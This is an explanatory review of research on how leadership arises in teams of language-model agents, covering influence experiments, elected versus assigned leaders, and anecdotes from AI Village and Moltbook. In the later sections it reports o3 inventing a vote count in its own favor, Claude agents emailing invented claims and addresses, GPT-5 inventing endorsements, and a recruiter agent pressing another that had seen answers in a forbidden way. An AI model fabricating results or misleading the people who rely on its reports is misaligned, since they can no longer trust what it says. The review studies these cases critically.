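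The study also used five sets of exam-style questions on which different models naturally excel. Its best-known result, that teams fall up to 41.1% short, comes from these questions and compares real teams with an ideal team that always picks the right member. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, at least one member had the right answer before the discussion for 47.5% of the questions. Teams that didn't know which member was the expert got 28% right, a shortfall of about 41% ((47.5 − 28) / 47.5). The best single model, GPT-5, got 29% right, almost the same as the team.

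The 41.1% shortfall comes from teams that didn't know who the expert was, although the paper's summary links it to teams that did. For teams that knew, the shortfall was about 24%. These teams still beat the best single model on four of the five question sets, but they had a hint about whom to trust on each question. With only 100 questions per set, some of these differences could be chance.

There is stronger evidence that a capable agent can't count on its teammates to follow its judgment. Agents do readily carry out each other's instructions, perhaps because an assignment is usually harder to compromise on than a ranking. A teammate can move a heater halfway up a list, but it can't easily half-accept a job. If this explanation is right, an agent may find it easier to lead by handing out work than by having good judgment.

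### Does writing more bring more influence?

No known study relates the number of messages an agent sends to whether others follow it, while controlling for skill. The closest is an experiment by Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. In 5,947 discussions, groups of five agents divided a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each agent represented a simulated person with their own preferences, who told it how long its messages should be, from about 5 to 100 words. The researchers assigned the length at random and gave each agent in a group a different model.

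They measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched the wishes of the person it represented. If that person wants a 40/30/20/10 split and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the four differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. Half their sum is 20, so the match is 80 out of 100.

People whose agents wrote longer messages got budgets closer to what they wanted. Message length was assigned at random, regardless of how strong the model was, so ability can't explain the effect. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later, cooperated less or gave exact figures. Telling agents to argue more logically made no significant difference. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than each of the other four models.

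This is good evidence that verbosity can bring influence, but it is only partly a test of babble. Each agent sent one message per round, so Anthis and colleagues varied the length of messages but not their number. Longer messages can also contain more reasons. A separate agent, the Policy Writer, drafted the budget after each round, so the longer messages may have swayed that agent more than the others. The task also had no right answer, so it can't show whether a talkative agent beats a more capable one.

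Longer messages can also make an agent that is wrong more persuasive. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), accuracy fell on most tasks as one agent's argument for a wrong answer grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. The larger of two Qwen models resisted this effect on ambiguous questions but not on clear ones.

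Talking a lot can backfire when agents have reason to distrust each other. *Time to Talk* (2025) studied Mafia, a game where players try to vote out secret opponents, and found that more talkative players were more likely to lose the vote. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that compliant, inconspicuous models can shape what a group does, partly by absorbing what others tell them.

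### Confidence and reputation

Confidence may matter more than either skill or talkativeness. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds. They measured an agent's competence as the probability it gave to the correct answer before the discussion, and its confidence as how strongly it favored any one answer, right or wrong.

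To estimate influence, they fitted a standard model of how opinions change:

*new belief* = *γ* × *first belief* + (1 − *γ*) × [*α* × *current belief* + (1 − *α*) × *weighted average of the others' beliefs*].

Here *γ* is an agent's stubbornness, meaning its attachment to its first opinion, and *α* is the weight it gives to its current opinion. An agent's influence is the share of the group's final opinion that comes from that agent's first opinion.

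Bause and colleagues found that confidence and competence were the strongest predictors of which agent had the most influence. An agent's confidence compared with its teammates' mattered more than its confidence alone. This is fairly reassuring if confident agents are usually right, but a confident agent that is wrong can lead the group to the wrong answer. Stubborn agents also had the most influence, partly because the model defines an agent with no attachment to its first opinion as having zero influence. The study didn't include how much each agent wrote as a variable, so confident agents might also have written more.

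An agent's influence also depends on how capable the others believe it is. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, used groups of three copies of one model, so no member was more capable than the others. A message had more effect on an agent's answer when its supposed author had a good track record than when the author had impressive professional status. Relying on track records is sensible, but these agents had only a description to go by. In a shared workspace, an agent might gain the same advantage by exaggerating its results.

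### Solving and coordinating are different skills

Even a perfect test of problem-solving might not identify the best leader. On the Borden task, agent\_4 made the breakthrough, but agent\_2 organized the work. Similarly, Weidmann and colleagues found that some human leaders got better results from their teams than their own puzzle-solving skill would predict.

A coordinator needs to know who is free, which attempts are duplicates and when a plan is out of date, and it has to notice when the group is wrong. *Leadership as Coordination Control* found that steering a team's discussion helps only if the team's first majority answer is unreliable, the team can correct it, and ordinary discussion wouldn't correct it. An agent doesn't have to know the answer to steer well in that situation. It may only need to see that the majority's reasons are weak and ask for another check.

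Putting the best solver in charge can waste its ability. Suppose a team has one agent that can complete ten jobs an hour and three that can complete six each, but loses a third of its work to duplication when nobody coordinates. Without a coordinator, the team finishes about 19 useful jobs an hour. If the best solver coordinates full time and prevents all the duplication, the other three finish 18. If one of the slower agents coordinates equally well instead, the team finishes 22.

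### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test this most directly by putting a capable agent, a talkative agent and a well-informed coordinator in the same team and seeing which one the others follow. They could build teams of five from copies of one model and give every copy the same instructions, with no mention of leadership.

1. One agent gets notes that help it solve the task. Solo trials beforehand confirm that it scores higher than the rest.
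2. A second agent can post three times as often as its teammates.
3. A third sees a live table of what everyone has tried. Separate trials confirm that this helps it plan a team's work but not solve the task alone.
4. The other two agents get nothing extra.
5. The software shuffles names, positions in the directory and the order of first turns, so that none of these favors one kind of agent.

The researchers would then count the instructions that teammates carried out, leaving out any steps a teammate had already announced.

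The experiment would need many teams because leaders are rare. If they appeared in about 12% of runs, the rough estimate for small Borden teams, 400 teams would produce around 50 leaders. If the advantages made no difference, about ten leaders would come from each of the five positions. Getting 25 from one position would be far more than chance would be likely to produce.

If the talkative agent became the leader, the researchers would still have to find out whether its extra posts contained useful information. They could run a second set of teams in which every agent posts equally often, but the software lengthens one agent's messages by restating their content. If teammates still followed that agent more than the others, the babble hypothesis would hold for agents too.

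## Do teams do better with an assigned, an elected or an emergent leader?

Elected leaders did better than assigned ones on average in both experiments that compared them, but the leader's character mattered more than how it was chosen. There is less evidence on emergent leaders. One study found that teams with an emergent leader succeeded less often, but its measure of leadership is crude. No known experiment has compared all three kinds of leader on the same task.

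The experiments also measure success differently. A team doing household chores does well if it finishes in few steps, a fishing community if its fish don't run out, and a team with divided data if every member submits the right answer. A 10% gain in one experiment therefore can't be compared with a 50% gain in another.

### Household chores

*Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in a simulated home. Most teams had three agents, which ran on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or a mixture of the two. To prepare afternoon tea, for example, the agents had to find items such as chocolate and juice and carry them to the coffee table. Each agent saw only the room it was in, so teammates could save time by sharing what they found. At each step, the agents took turns to send messages or stay silent, then acted.

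Without a leader, agents repeated each other's messages and got in each other's way. In the mixed team, more than half of the behavior the researchers labeled was assigning tasks, correcting teammates or asking for help, while fewer than 10% of messages asked for guidance. When the prompt named a leader, more than 60% of the leader's messages gave orders, and its teammates gave fewer orders.

Naming a leader shortened the work by 9.76% in GPT-3.5 teams, 9.61% in mixed teams and 5.28% in GPT-4 teams, based on 20 runs of each kind. The largest of these gains would save about six steps on a 60-step job. Communication rose only slightly, and in some teams it fell. The paper's introduction mentions gains of up to 30%, far more than in any of these three comparisons.

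Even the smaller gains are uncertain. Guo and colleagues call the GPT-3.5 result statistically significant, but their p-values match one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which also checks whether a leader slows the team down, would give a p-value of about 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05.

In another version, GPT-4 agents elected a leader about every nine steps. (GPT-3.5 agents ignored the request to vote.) The GPT-4 teams with elections finished faster than teams with one fixed leader and communicated much more, although the difference in speed is again significant only in a one-sided test. One agent supported a teammate who had found an item the team needed, giving that as its reason, but the researchers usually couldn't tell whether a vote had any reasoning behind it. If the votes were mostly arbitrary, the teams may have gained from changing leaders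 often rather than from choosing them well. Rotating the leadership at random would have tested this.

Guo and colleagues found a similar result. They had language models review each run and rewrite the team's instructions for the next one. One of the best sets of instructions let leadership move between agents. On six new tasks, teams with these instructions finished faster than teams with a fixed GPT-4 leader, mainly because they did better on the three harder tasks.

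Mixed teams also worked faster when GPT-4 led them than when GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 teams worked faster still when a person took over as leader, though only three people tried this. These models are now far out of date, so the experiment is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how large the effect would be today.

### Elections at a fishing lake

Faulkner and colleagues compared assigned and elected leaders on a larger scale, with 640 simulations. Their agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each agent wants a large catch, but the game ends early if fewer than 5 tons remain. Otherwise it lasts six cycles. In groups with elections, each cycle works as follows.

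1. Four candidates each write an agenda for the cycle.
2. The other agents read the agendas in random order and vote. The candidate with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties.
3. Every agent privately decides how much to catch. The winner's agenda guides them, but nothing forces them to follow it.
4. The leader, which alone sees what each agent really caught, writes a report and opens a discussion. It can lie in the report.
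5. The remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the lake's limit.

The most that each agent can take while letting the lake refill is

*sustainable catch* = (*S* × *r* − *M*) / (*k* × *r*),

where *S* is the current stock, *r* the growth factor, *M* the lake's limit and *k* the number of agents. With a full lake, eight agents and the average growth factor of 2, this is (200 − 100) / 16, or 6.25 tons each. The group takes 50 tons, and the other 50 double to 100. In a group of 20, each agent can take only 2.5 tons.

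The groups of eight ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the groups of 20 on GPT-4.1. The prompts encouraged honesty in half of the simulations and allowed agents to mislead each other in the other half. Each candidate was competitive (wanting to outdo the others), individualistic (caring only about its own catch), prosocial (wanting everyone to do well) or altruistic (sacrificing its own catch for the group). For comparison, some groups had a single leader with one of these characters for the whole game, and others had no leader.

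Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. Averaging their published results over all eight combinations of model, group size and honesty setting gives smaller gains of about 43% in catch and 58% in survival time. It is unclear how they combined the results to get the higher figures. The table shows the averages for each kind of leader.

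| Leader | Cycles survived (out of 6) | Total catch (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, prosocial | 5.5 | 188 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 5.3 | 170 |
| Elected | 4.7 | 172 |
| None | 3.0 | 120 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 2.6 | 141 |
| Fixed, competitive | 1.1 | 101 |

The best groups had a fixed leader who cared about everyone's catch, but elections did better on average because a quarter of the fixed leaders were competitive and nearly always ruined the lake in the first cycle. The researchers note that elections reduce the risk of being stuck with a bad leader, which is useful when a group doesn't know its candidates' characters.

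Gemini groups survived for less time with a fixed leader than without one. When the prompts encouraged honesty, groups with a fixed leader lasted 4.62 cycles on average and leaderless groups lasted 5.90. When the prompts allowed deception, the averages were 3.80 and 5.20. Competitive leaders explain nearly all of the gap in the honest groups, since groups with the other three kinds of leader lasted 5.83 cycles on average. The honest leaderless groups survived largely by catching less fish. They caught only 114 tons in total, while groups with a fixed leader caught 190.

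A weakness in all of these results is that the groups differed in more than how they got a leader. A leaderless group of eight contained eight neutral agents, a group with a fixed leader had one agent with a special character, and a group with elections had four. Altruistic candidates sometimes caught less than a ton per cycle, which helped the lake whether or not they won. A fairer test would put the same four characters in every group and vary only whether the group elects one of them, the software appoints one at random, or nobody leads.

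Leaders were also the only agents that saw the true catches. Some of the benefit of having a leader may come from one agent being able to tell the group how much it is really taking. A neutral bookkeeper might do this too.

### When one agent receives most of the messages

Neither experiment checked whether a leader emerged in the groups without an official one. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did look for emergent leaders. They split each task's data among the members of a team of 2 to 100 agents, and the team fully succeeded only if every member submitted the correct answer. All agents in a team ran on the same model: DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-Next-80B.

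The researchers counted an agent as a leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. If the agents in a team receive an average of 10 messages, an agent that receives 16 counts as a leader.

| Type of task | Example | Runs with a leader | Success with a leader | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining everyone's results | Find the largest number | 27.5% | 56.8% | 62.1% |
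| Exchanging data with neighbors | Compute a running total | 21.8% | 23.5% | 59.0% |
| Exchanging data with everyone | Sort all the numbers | 23.8% | 0% | 33.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an emergent leader hurts performance on the hardest tasks because the volume of data overwhelms it. The table doesn't support a claim that strong, because they didn't assign leaders at random, and something else may have caused both the failures and the concentration of messages. Team size is an obvious candidate. Success on the hardest tasks fell to zero in teams of 50 or more, so if large teams were also more likely to have a leader, the leader would look harmful even if it made no difference.

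The table also appears to cover only an unusually successful subset of the runs, and the paper doesn't give the subset's size. The table's figures imply that about 25% of runs on the hardest tasks succeeded, but DeepSeek, the best of the three models, averaged only 11.7% on those tasks.

Receiving many messages is also weak evidence of leadership. In one task, nearly all messages went to agent 0, much as most of the Civ50 colony first wrote to Ada, who was listed first. Some prompts encouraged agents to find a coordinator, and one included the question, "Can you identify a leader to collect and compare results?" The setup therefore helped produce these leaders, and many may only have collected results without ever telling anyone what to do.

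Teams seem to have difficulty gathering the data and getting all the agents to agree on the result. The difficulty of the tasks for a single agent doesn't fully explain the teams' failures. GPT-OSS-120B solved 43% of the hardest tasks alone when it had all the data that 20 agents would otherwise share, but teams of 20 solved only 7%. An agent that had collected everything should therefore have had a fair chance of finding the answer. If a leader was overwhelmed, it probably wasn't because its prompt was full, since DeepSeek agents used 7.5% of the available space on average and never more than 77%.

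The logs fit this explanation. The most common failure was submitting too early. In one run, an agent in a team of 100 submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 teammates. In a successful run on an easier task, four agents sent their partial results to agent 0, which computed the average and sent it back. All five checked the answer and submitted it within four rounds.

Discussing strategy first may be a simpler way to improve a team's results than giving it a leader. When Liu and colleagues added a planning round before any data exchange, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 39.9% to 47.2% on the neighbor tasks and from 11.5% to 17.8% on the hardest tasks. These agents sent each other direct messages, and the researchers ran each setup only once, so the gains are tentative.

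### When every worker waits for orders

The clearest case of an assigned leader doing harm comes from Wang and colleagues' orchestrated teams, in which one agent directed nine workers. On three tasks, these teams did worse than flat teams and even worse than agents working independently.

The likely reason is that workers spent time waiting. If each of nine workers could make an attempt every two minutes, as on the Borden task, an orchestrator giving orders one at a time would have to read a result and write a new order about every 13 seconds to keep them all busy. It could hand out several steps at once, but some would be out of date by the time a worker reached them. Agents in a flat team can choose their own next step whenever they are free.

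But unlike the flat teams, the orchestrated teams had an assigned leader and workers who couldn't talk to each other. Either difference could have lowered the scores. Workers who can't talk to each other can't share a useful trick or warn a teammate about a mistake, for example. In Guo and colleagues' teams, agents with a leader could still message anyone, and the teams didn't slow down. In *When Agents Coordinate*, naming one agent the coordinator also made no reliable difference. Together, these results suggest that giving an agent the title of leader does little harm unless everything has to pass through that agent, which can harm the team's work a lot.

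*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, a study of self-organizing teams with up to 256 agents, favors letting agents organize themselves. Its teams formed only shallow hierarchies even on the hardest tasks, which meant that few agents had to wait for a long chain of others. This is evidence that large teams can work with very little hierarchy. It is weaker evidence about emergent leaders, because one agent can depend on another's work without taking orders from it.

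### Does everyone need to know who leads?

An emergent leader is not officially announced, so it is useful to know how much an announcement matters. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) varied the announcement in Port of Mars, a game about a settlement on Mars.

The settlement's health starts at 100 and falls by 25 every round, and random events can lower it further. Each of the five agents receives ten coins per round, which it can spend on restoring health, at one health point per coin, or on resources that help it earn personal points. If the health reaches zero, everyone loses. If the settlement survives nine rounds, the agent with the most personal points wins. Offsetting the regular loss takes 25 of the group's 50 coins each round, so each agent has an incentive to let the others pay.

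The agents all ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash and ranged from competitive to altruistic. The researchers named each of them leader in different games and varied who knew about the appointment. The published win rates imply the following survival rates, averaged over the five leaders.

| Who knew about the leader | Settlements that survived |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 83% |
| Only the leader, who could tell the others | 67% |
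| Everyone except the leader | 67% |
| Nobody, because there was no leader | 81% |

Slumbers and colleagues compare the first three versions and conclude that a recognized leader helps. But compared with an earlier experiment in which the same five characters had no leader, announcing a leader made almost no difference, and naming one that only some of the agents knew about was associated with more failures. The reason for the additional failures is unclear.

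The setup also limits what the game can show about following. A single call to the model wrote the whole planning discussion, including every agent's lines. The agents then made their spending decisions separately, based on a summary. So the leader never had to persuade anyone in conversation, and the "private" leader's lines were written in the same call as everyone else's.

### Why do the results differ?

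The table brings together the main comparisons.

| Experiment | Task | Team size | Models | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Housework | 3 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Assigned leader or none | 5–10% faster with a leader, mostly not significant |
| Guo and colleagues | Housework | 3 | GPT-4 | Elected or assigned leader | Elected faster, but with more messages |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Shared fishing lake | 8 or 20 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Elected, fixed or no leader | Elected best on average, fixed prosocial best overall |
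| Liu and colleagues | Computing with divided data | 2–100 | DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next-80B | Runs with or without an emergent leader | Lower success with a leader, but only a correlation |
| Wang and colleagues | Three long problem-solving tasks | 10 | Qwen3.8-27B | Orchestrated team, flat team or independent agents | Orchestrated worst |
| Slumbers and colleagues | Mars settlement | 5 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Announced, half-known or no leader | Announced about equal to none, half-known worse |

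Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what a leader could add to each task. At the lake, no agent can protect the stock alone, and a group that agrees on a limit catches more in the long run. An agenda that everyone reads helps the group agree on one. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, each agent had the whole problem and could solve it alone, so a leader had less to coordinate and was more likely to delay the work. The housework falls in between, because agents could work separately but wasted steps when two went after the same item.

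It also matters which agents hold the information. The leader at the lake saw every agent's true catch, which made it the natural agent to propose a limit. In the divided-data tasks, every agent started with an equally important piece, so a leader first had to collect them all. Collecting data this way works well for a task like finding the largest number, where each teammate sends one number. It works much less well for sorting, because the leader has to take in all the data and send the complete result back to everyone.

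Elections help most when a bad leader can do a lot of damage. Agents at the lake elected a leader every cycle and only had to avoid the competitive candidates, whose agendas apparently gave voters enough reason to reject them. They didn't need to find the best candidate, which groups often fail to do, as the elections with human and model voters showed. The right to replace a leader helps little if nobody uses it, though, and in the AI Village, DeepSeek won its second election unanimously.

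The results on selfish leaders seem contradictory. Competitive leaders ruined the lake almost at once, but the Mars settlement survived more often under its more selfish leaders than under its most generous ones. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that selfish leaders urged others to contribute while holding back themselves. In one game, the most competitive agent told the group that the settlement's health came first, then planned to contribute as little as possible. Generous leaders were already giving nearly all they could, so leading could not make them give much more.

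The difference between the games may explain much of this contradiction. On Mars, the competitive agent was in the group no matter who led it, and it could withhold only its own ten coins. At the lake, appointing a competitive leader also added a competitive fisher to a group of otherwise neutral agents. These leaders' catches averaged between 23 and 65 tons per cycle, at least five times one agent's sustainable share of a full lake with average growth. The lake experiment therefore can't separate the damage done by a greedy member from that done by a greedy leader's instructions.

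### What remains unexplained

Some results don't fit this account. When the task was to find the largest number, runs with a leader succeeded slightly less often than runs without one (56.8% compared with 62.1%). One collector should be most useful on this kind of task, and Liu and colleagues describe that arrangement as the best one in theory. The gap could be chance, but there is no sign of the expected benefit.

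The effect of elections also varies between models, and nobody has explained why. When the prompts allowed deception, groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents survived for an average of 3.33 cycles with elected leaders, 3.40 with no leader and 3.65 with fixed leaders. Under the same prompts, Gemini groups lasted 5.77 cycles with elected leaders and 5.20 without a leader, while GPT-4o groups lasted 4.13 and 1.90. GPT-4.1 candidates may have been better at misleading voters, GPT-4.1 voters may have been worse at noticing dishonest agendas, or the difference may come from the small number of games, since each average for a leaderless group is based on only ten.

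## How far do these reports rest on anecdote?

Most of the best-known stories of AI agents taking charge are anecdotes. Each describes one episode or one run, and nobody knows how typical it was. Wang and colleagues documented one such story well by checking agent\_2's hours in charge against the judge's log, but agent\_2's team was one of 707. Other stories are weaker because a prompt, a person or an agent's false report could explain what looks like leadership.

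### One episode out of how many?

A long project will produce striking episodes even if they are rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the other agents, by coincidence, do roughly what one agent has just suggested. Over 400 days this should happen about four times, and the chance that it never happens is under 2%. An observer who writes up only those four days will describe a group with a leader, even though every sentence in the account may be true.

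A single run has a similar problem, because it offers nothing to compare the result with. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game, it tried three versions of their instructions. One version named an agent CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. The resulting games ran too fast for a person to play, and their interfaces were hard to understand. The games were also bad in the two versions without a CEO, so the CEO probably wasn't the cause. Without those versions, the results might have looked like evidence against putting one agent in charge. Civ50 has no such comparison, so nobody can say what Ada's leadership did for the colony.

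Retellings often obscure what the experimenters set up. One Giant Leap's *AI villages are weird*, a newsletter article, mentions that the Valentine's Day party in Smallville started with a single prompt. It then says the guests decided to attend independently and "without central coordination", although a host planned the party and invited people. The article is more careful about Minecraft, noting that the vivid press accounts of governments and currencies rest on interviews and demonstrations.

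Some stories contain too little detail to check. One viral claim is that four models left alone in a chat formed a hierarchy by day two. That version leaves out which models were used and who ran the chat, so readers have no log to consult. It also leaves out whether the models were given personas, and a prompt that made one model ambitious and another obliging could have produced the hierarchy by itself. "Hierarchy" could mean that three models carried out the fourth one's instructions, or only that one model wrote like a manager. Without the transcript and the prompts, the claim is not evidence that a leader emerged.

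### Who was behind Moltbook's famous agents?

Failure First's report on hierarchies on Moltbook, the social network for agents, describes an agent named Shellraiser as a "dominant authoritarian figure", but the reported upvotes undermine that description. According to The AI Times' *48 Hours of Moltbook* (2026), Shellraiser's manifesto received 316,000 upvotes when the site had just over 30,000 registered agents. If each agent had one vote, about nine in ten of those upvotes could not be genuine. Even genuine upvotes would be weak evidence of leadership, since an agent can upvote a manifesto without acting on it.

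The number of registered agents is unreliable too. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million agents, or roughly 94 per owner. According to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*, Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had registered 500,000 accounts using a single agent.

A post under an agent's name may not come from that agent. Nagli gained access to credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on Moltbook, and 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of the site's agents. According to Science News, some people have since said they wrote some of the most alarming posts themselves. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* adds that many of the most popular X posts about the site were fake.

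In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate human influence from the agents' own activity using the timing of their posts. OpenClaw, the software that runs the agents, wakes each one at set intervals, with a recommended minimum of four hours between visits to Moltbook. The agent then reads the site and decides whether to post. But its owner can tell it to post at any time. Li therefore expected agents acting on their own to post regularly and agents prompted by people to post irregularly.

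Li scored agents by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. If the gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour, the score is 0.25. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. The data covered 55,932 agents over two weeks, but only 9,838 had written the five posts needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear.

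Li then looked for the first post about each of six famous topics, and compared how common each topic was before and after a shutdown of about 44 hours that followed the discovery of the security problem. Owners had to log their agents in again afterward, so a topic that depended on human effort should have become less common.

| Topic | First author's posting pattern | Decline after the restart |
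|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| "Crustafarianism", a religion about crustaceans | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Manifestos against humanity | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
| Agents writing about "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| A secret language for agents | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

Li's main conclusion is that none of these topics started with a clearly autonomous agent. But Li could classify only four of the six first authors, and about 15% of the accounts Li scored were autonomous agents. Four scored accounts picked at random would include no autonomous agent about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51), so the result is weak evidence that people were especially likely to be behind the famous topics.

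The declines are also hard to interpret. Posts about "my human" fell more than posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency, but Li attributes the phrase to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A topic can evidently decline sharply even if it never depended on people's prompts, and some topics may have gone out of fashion.

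The timing measure can also misclassify agents. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts at random on half of its visits would score about 0.71, which counts as unclear. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous. The shutdown could make even a perfectly regular agent look human-controlled. An agent that posted 22 times, at four-hour intervals except for one 44-hour gap, would score well above 1 if that gap were included.

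The opposite mistake, counting behavior that a person set up as autonomous, matters more for stories about leaders. An owner can write "you are the king of the agents" into an agent's personality file and then leave the agent alone. The agent would proclaim itself king on a regular schedule and count as autonomous, although a person had assigned it the role.

Li checks the method mainly by looking at which agents returned first after the shutdown. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents posting had irregular patterns, which Li takes as a sign that people were bringing their agents back. But elsewhere Li explains a high share of autonomous agents over the first few days by saying that they resumed before people did. The two figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations conflict. Li also acknowledges having no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous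 to test the method on.

It is still likely that people wrote or prompted many of the famous posts. The best evidence is the open database and the people who came forward, and the timing data adds some support.

Li's findings about comments are more convincing. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the main sample, nearly all of them on February 5, 2026. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one script or operator ran them. Anyone who looked for leaders by counting replies that week would partly have been counting comments from these four accounts.

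Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests telling real behavior from role-play by checking whether it has causes and effects outside the conversation. If agents complained about their memory and then built memory software that people adopted, the effect would be real even if the agents were role-playing. A supposed leader passes a similar test if other agents changed their work because of its orders and the change shows up in a file, a score or a bank account, but Shellraiser's upvotes don't show such a change.

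### When the agents supply the facts

Agents also make false claims about who is in charge. The clearest case, from Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, again involves o3 in the AI Village. o3 took the lead while the agents were planning their first event in 2025, and human viewers urged the group to hold an election. Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted to keep o3, Claude Opus 4 voted against, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the vote because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 concluded that it should remain leader by default.

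Viewers then encouraged a public vote. When they asked for the results, o3 made them up in its own favor without checking. Sonnet checked the votes and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position.

A report based on o3's messages would have described a leader that survived two votes. It might also have missed that the pressure for both votes came from people. In this case a teammate could check the count, but agents often have no independent record to check another agent's claims against.

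Tekofsky stops short of calling o3 a liar. Sage had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours and had not seen one state an intention to lie and then do so. She thinks o3 often fills gaps with plausible placeholders and later forgets that it invented them, probably when it shortens its memory file. She found that o3 did this unusually often compared with other models, though she gives no counts. These inventions are equally misleading about who led, whether or not o3 meant to deceive.

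Claude agents made things up too. Over two weeks, four of them tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Most of the emails contained false claims, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

The false claims about Heifer International grew as they passed between agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its teammates that the charity had declined their benefits eligibility tool but had also "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1 received its own rejection and understood it correctly, but dozens of emails later it was telling people that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. It did so even though its memory file contained the rejection alongside Sonnet's claim.

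Most of the agents wrote fairly accurate emails about a puzzle game at first, but drifted from the facts after five to ten messages. Later emails included invented testimonials and player numbers. A report that quoted only an agent's first email would give the opposite impression from one that quoted only its twentieth.

The comparison between models is partly anecdotal, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had written only seven emails each and o3 had written none. Tekofsky calls Gemini the most honest agent in the Village so far, but if the Claude agents needed five to ten emails to start drifting from the truth, seven may be too few to tell. GPT-5 did invent endorsements, however, so the number of emails can't explain the whole difference.

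Models that summarize the logs can also introduce errors. According to AI Village, agents in the Village can ask a question about its history, and another model reads the transcript and answers. A wrong answer could give the agents false beliefs about their own past. Wijk and colleagues, who used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts from the July 2026 incident, found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. If that agent had appointed itself coordinator, the summary could easily present its authority as fact.

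### Did the message board have a "Big Man"?

People can exaggerate in the same way when they retell the record. Wijk and colleagues describe PHASEONE[big], the best-known agent on the July 2026 message board, as a key coordinator that assigned tasks. Ten days after their report, Policy Tensor (2026) wrote in *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* that PHASEONE[big] "leads the swarm" and called the group a "Big Man polity". The blog post calls the agent "he" and repeats another writer's description of a later group on the board as the "third civilization".

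Anthropologists use "Big Man" for a leader who holds no formal office and gains followers through persuasion and generosity. The term partly fits PHASEONE[big], which had no formal role and gained influence by finding work for others.

Some agents also followed others at the risk of failing their own tasks. PHASEONE[big] gave certain agents the job of recruiter, and the recruiters persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments that carried this risk. Those agents may not have had much to lose, however. One recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had already spoiled its chances by seeing the answer in a forbidden way, and so had no score to lose.

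The term is misleading if it suggests that everything depended on one agent. Other agents sent about 90% of the assignments even while PHASEONE[big] was active, and many were working on the same projects before it began to coordinate them. The record fits a network with several coordinators better than a group with one ruler.

Policy Tensor also claims that nobody trained the agents to accept a self-appointed leader. That may be true in a narrow sense, but one researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That training could explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate this possibility, so it is too early to call the hierarchy spontaneous in any strong sense.

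The most valuable part of the blog post is its question about how nearly identical agents came to play such different roles. Policy Tensor proposes that the work already on the board shaped what later arrivals did. Researchers could test this by giving identical newcomers boards with different histories. Calling the group a polity doesn't make the explanation more or less likely.

"Civilization" does reflect something real, since a later set of agents adopted the first group's method of signing messages, but a plain description of that custom tells the reader more. The word also suggests lasting institutions and generations of members, while the activity that Wijk and colleagues examined on the board lasted about five days. Both labels add comparisons to the record without adding observations.

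### What can watching agents reveal?

Researchers design experiments around questions they already have. Sage instead gave agents open-ended goals and read what they did, and found an imaginary mailing list and an agent that announced a false election result. A researcher designing a test of leadership would probably not have included either.

One verified case is also enough to refute the claim that agents never do something, and it can justify a precaution before anyone knows how common the behavior is. An operator who has read about o3's vote has good reason to count votes with ordinary software, even if only one agent in a thousand would invent a result.

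Public logs let outsiders check a story and look for evidence against it. After the programmer Rob Pike received an unwanted thank-you email from an agent in the Village, Simon Willison, another programmer, set out to reconstruct what had happened. Readers can't do this with experiments that publish only averages.

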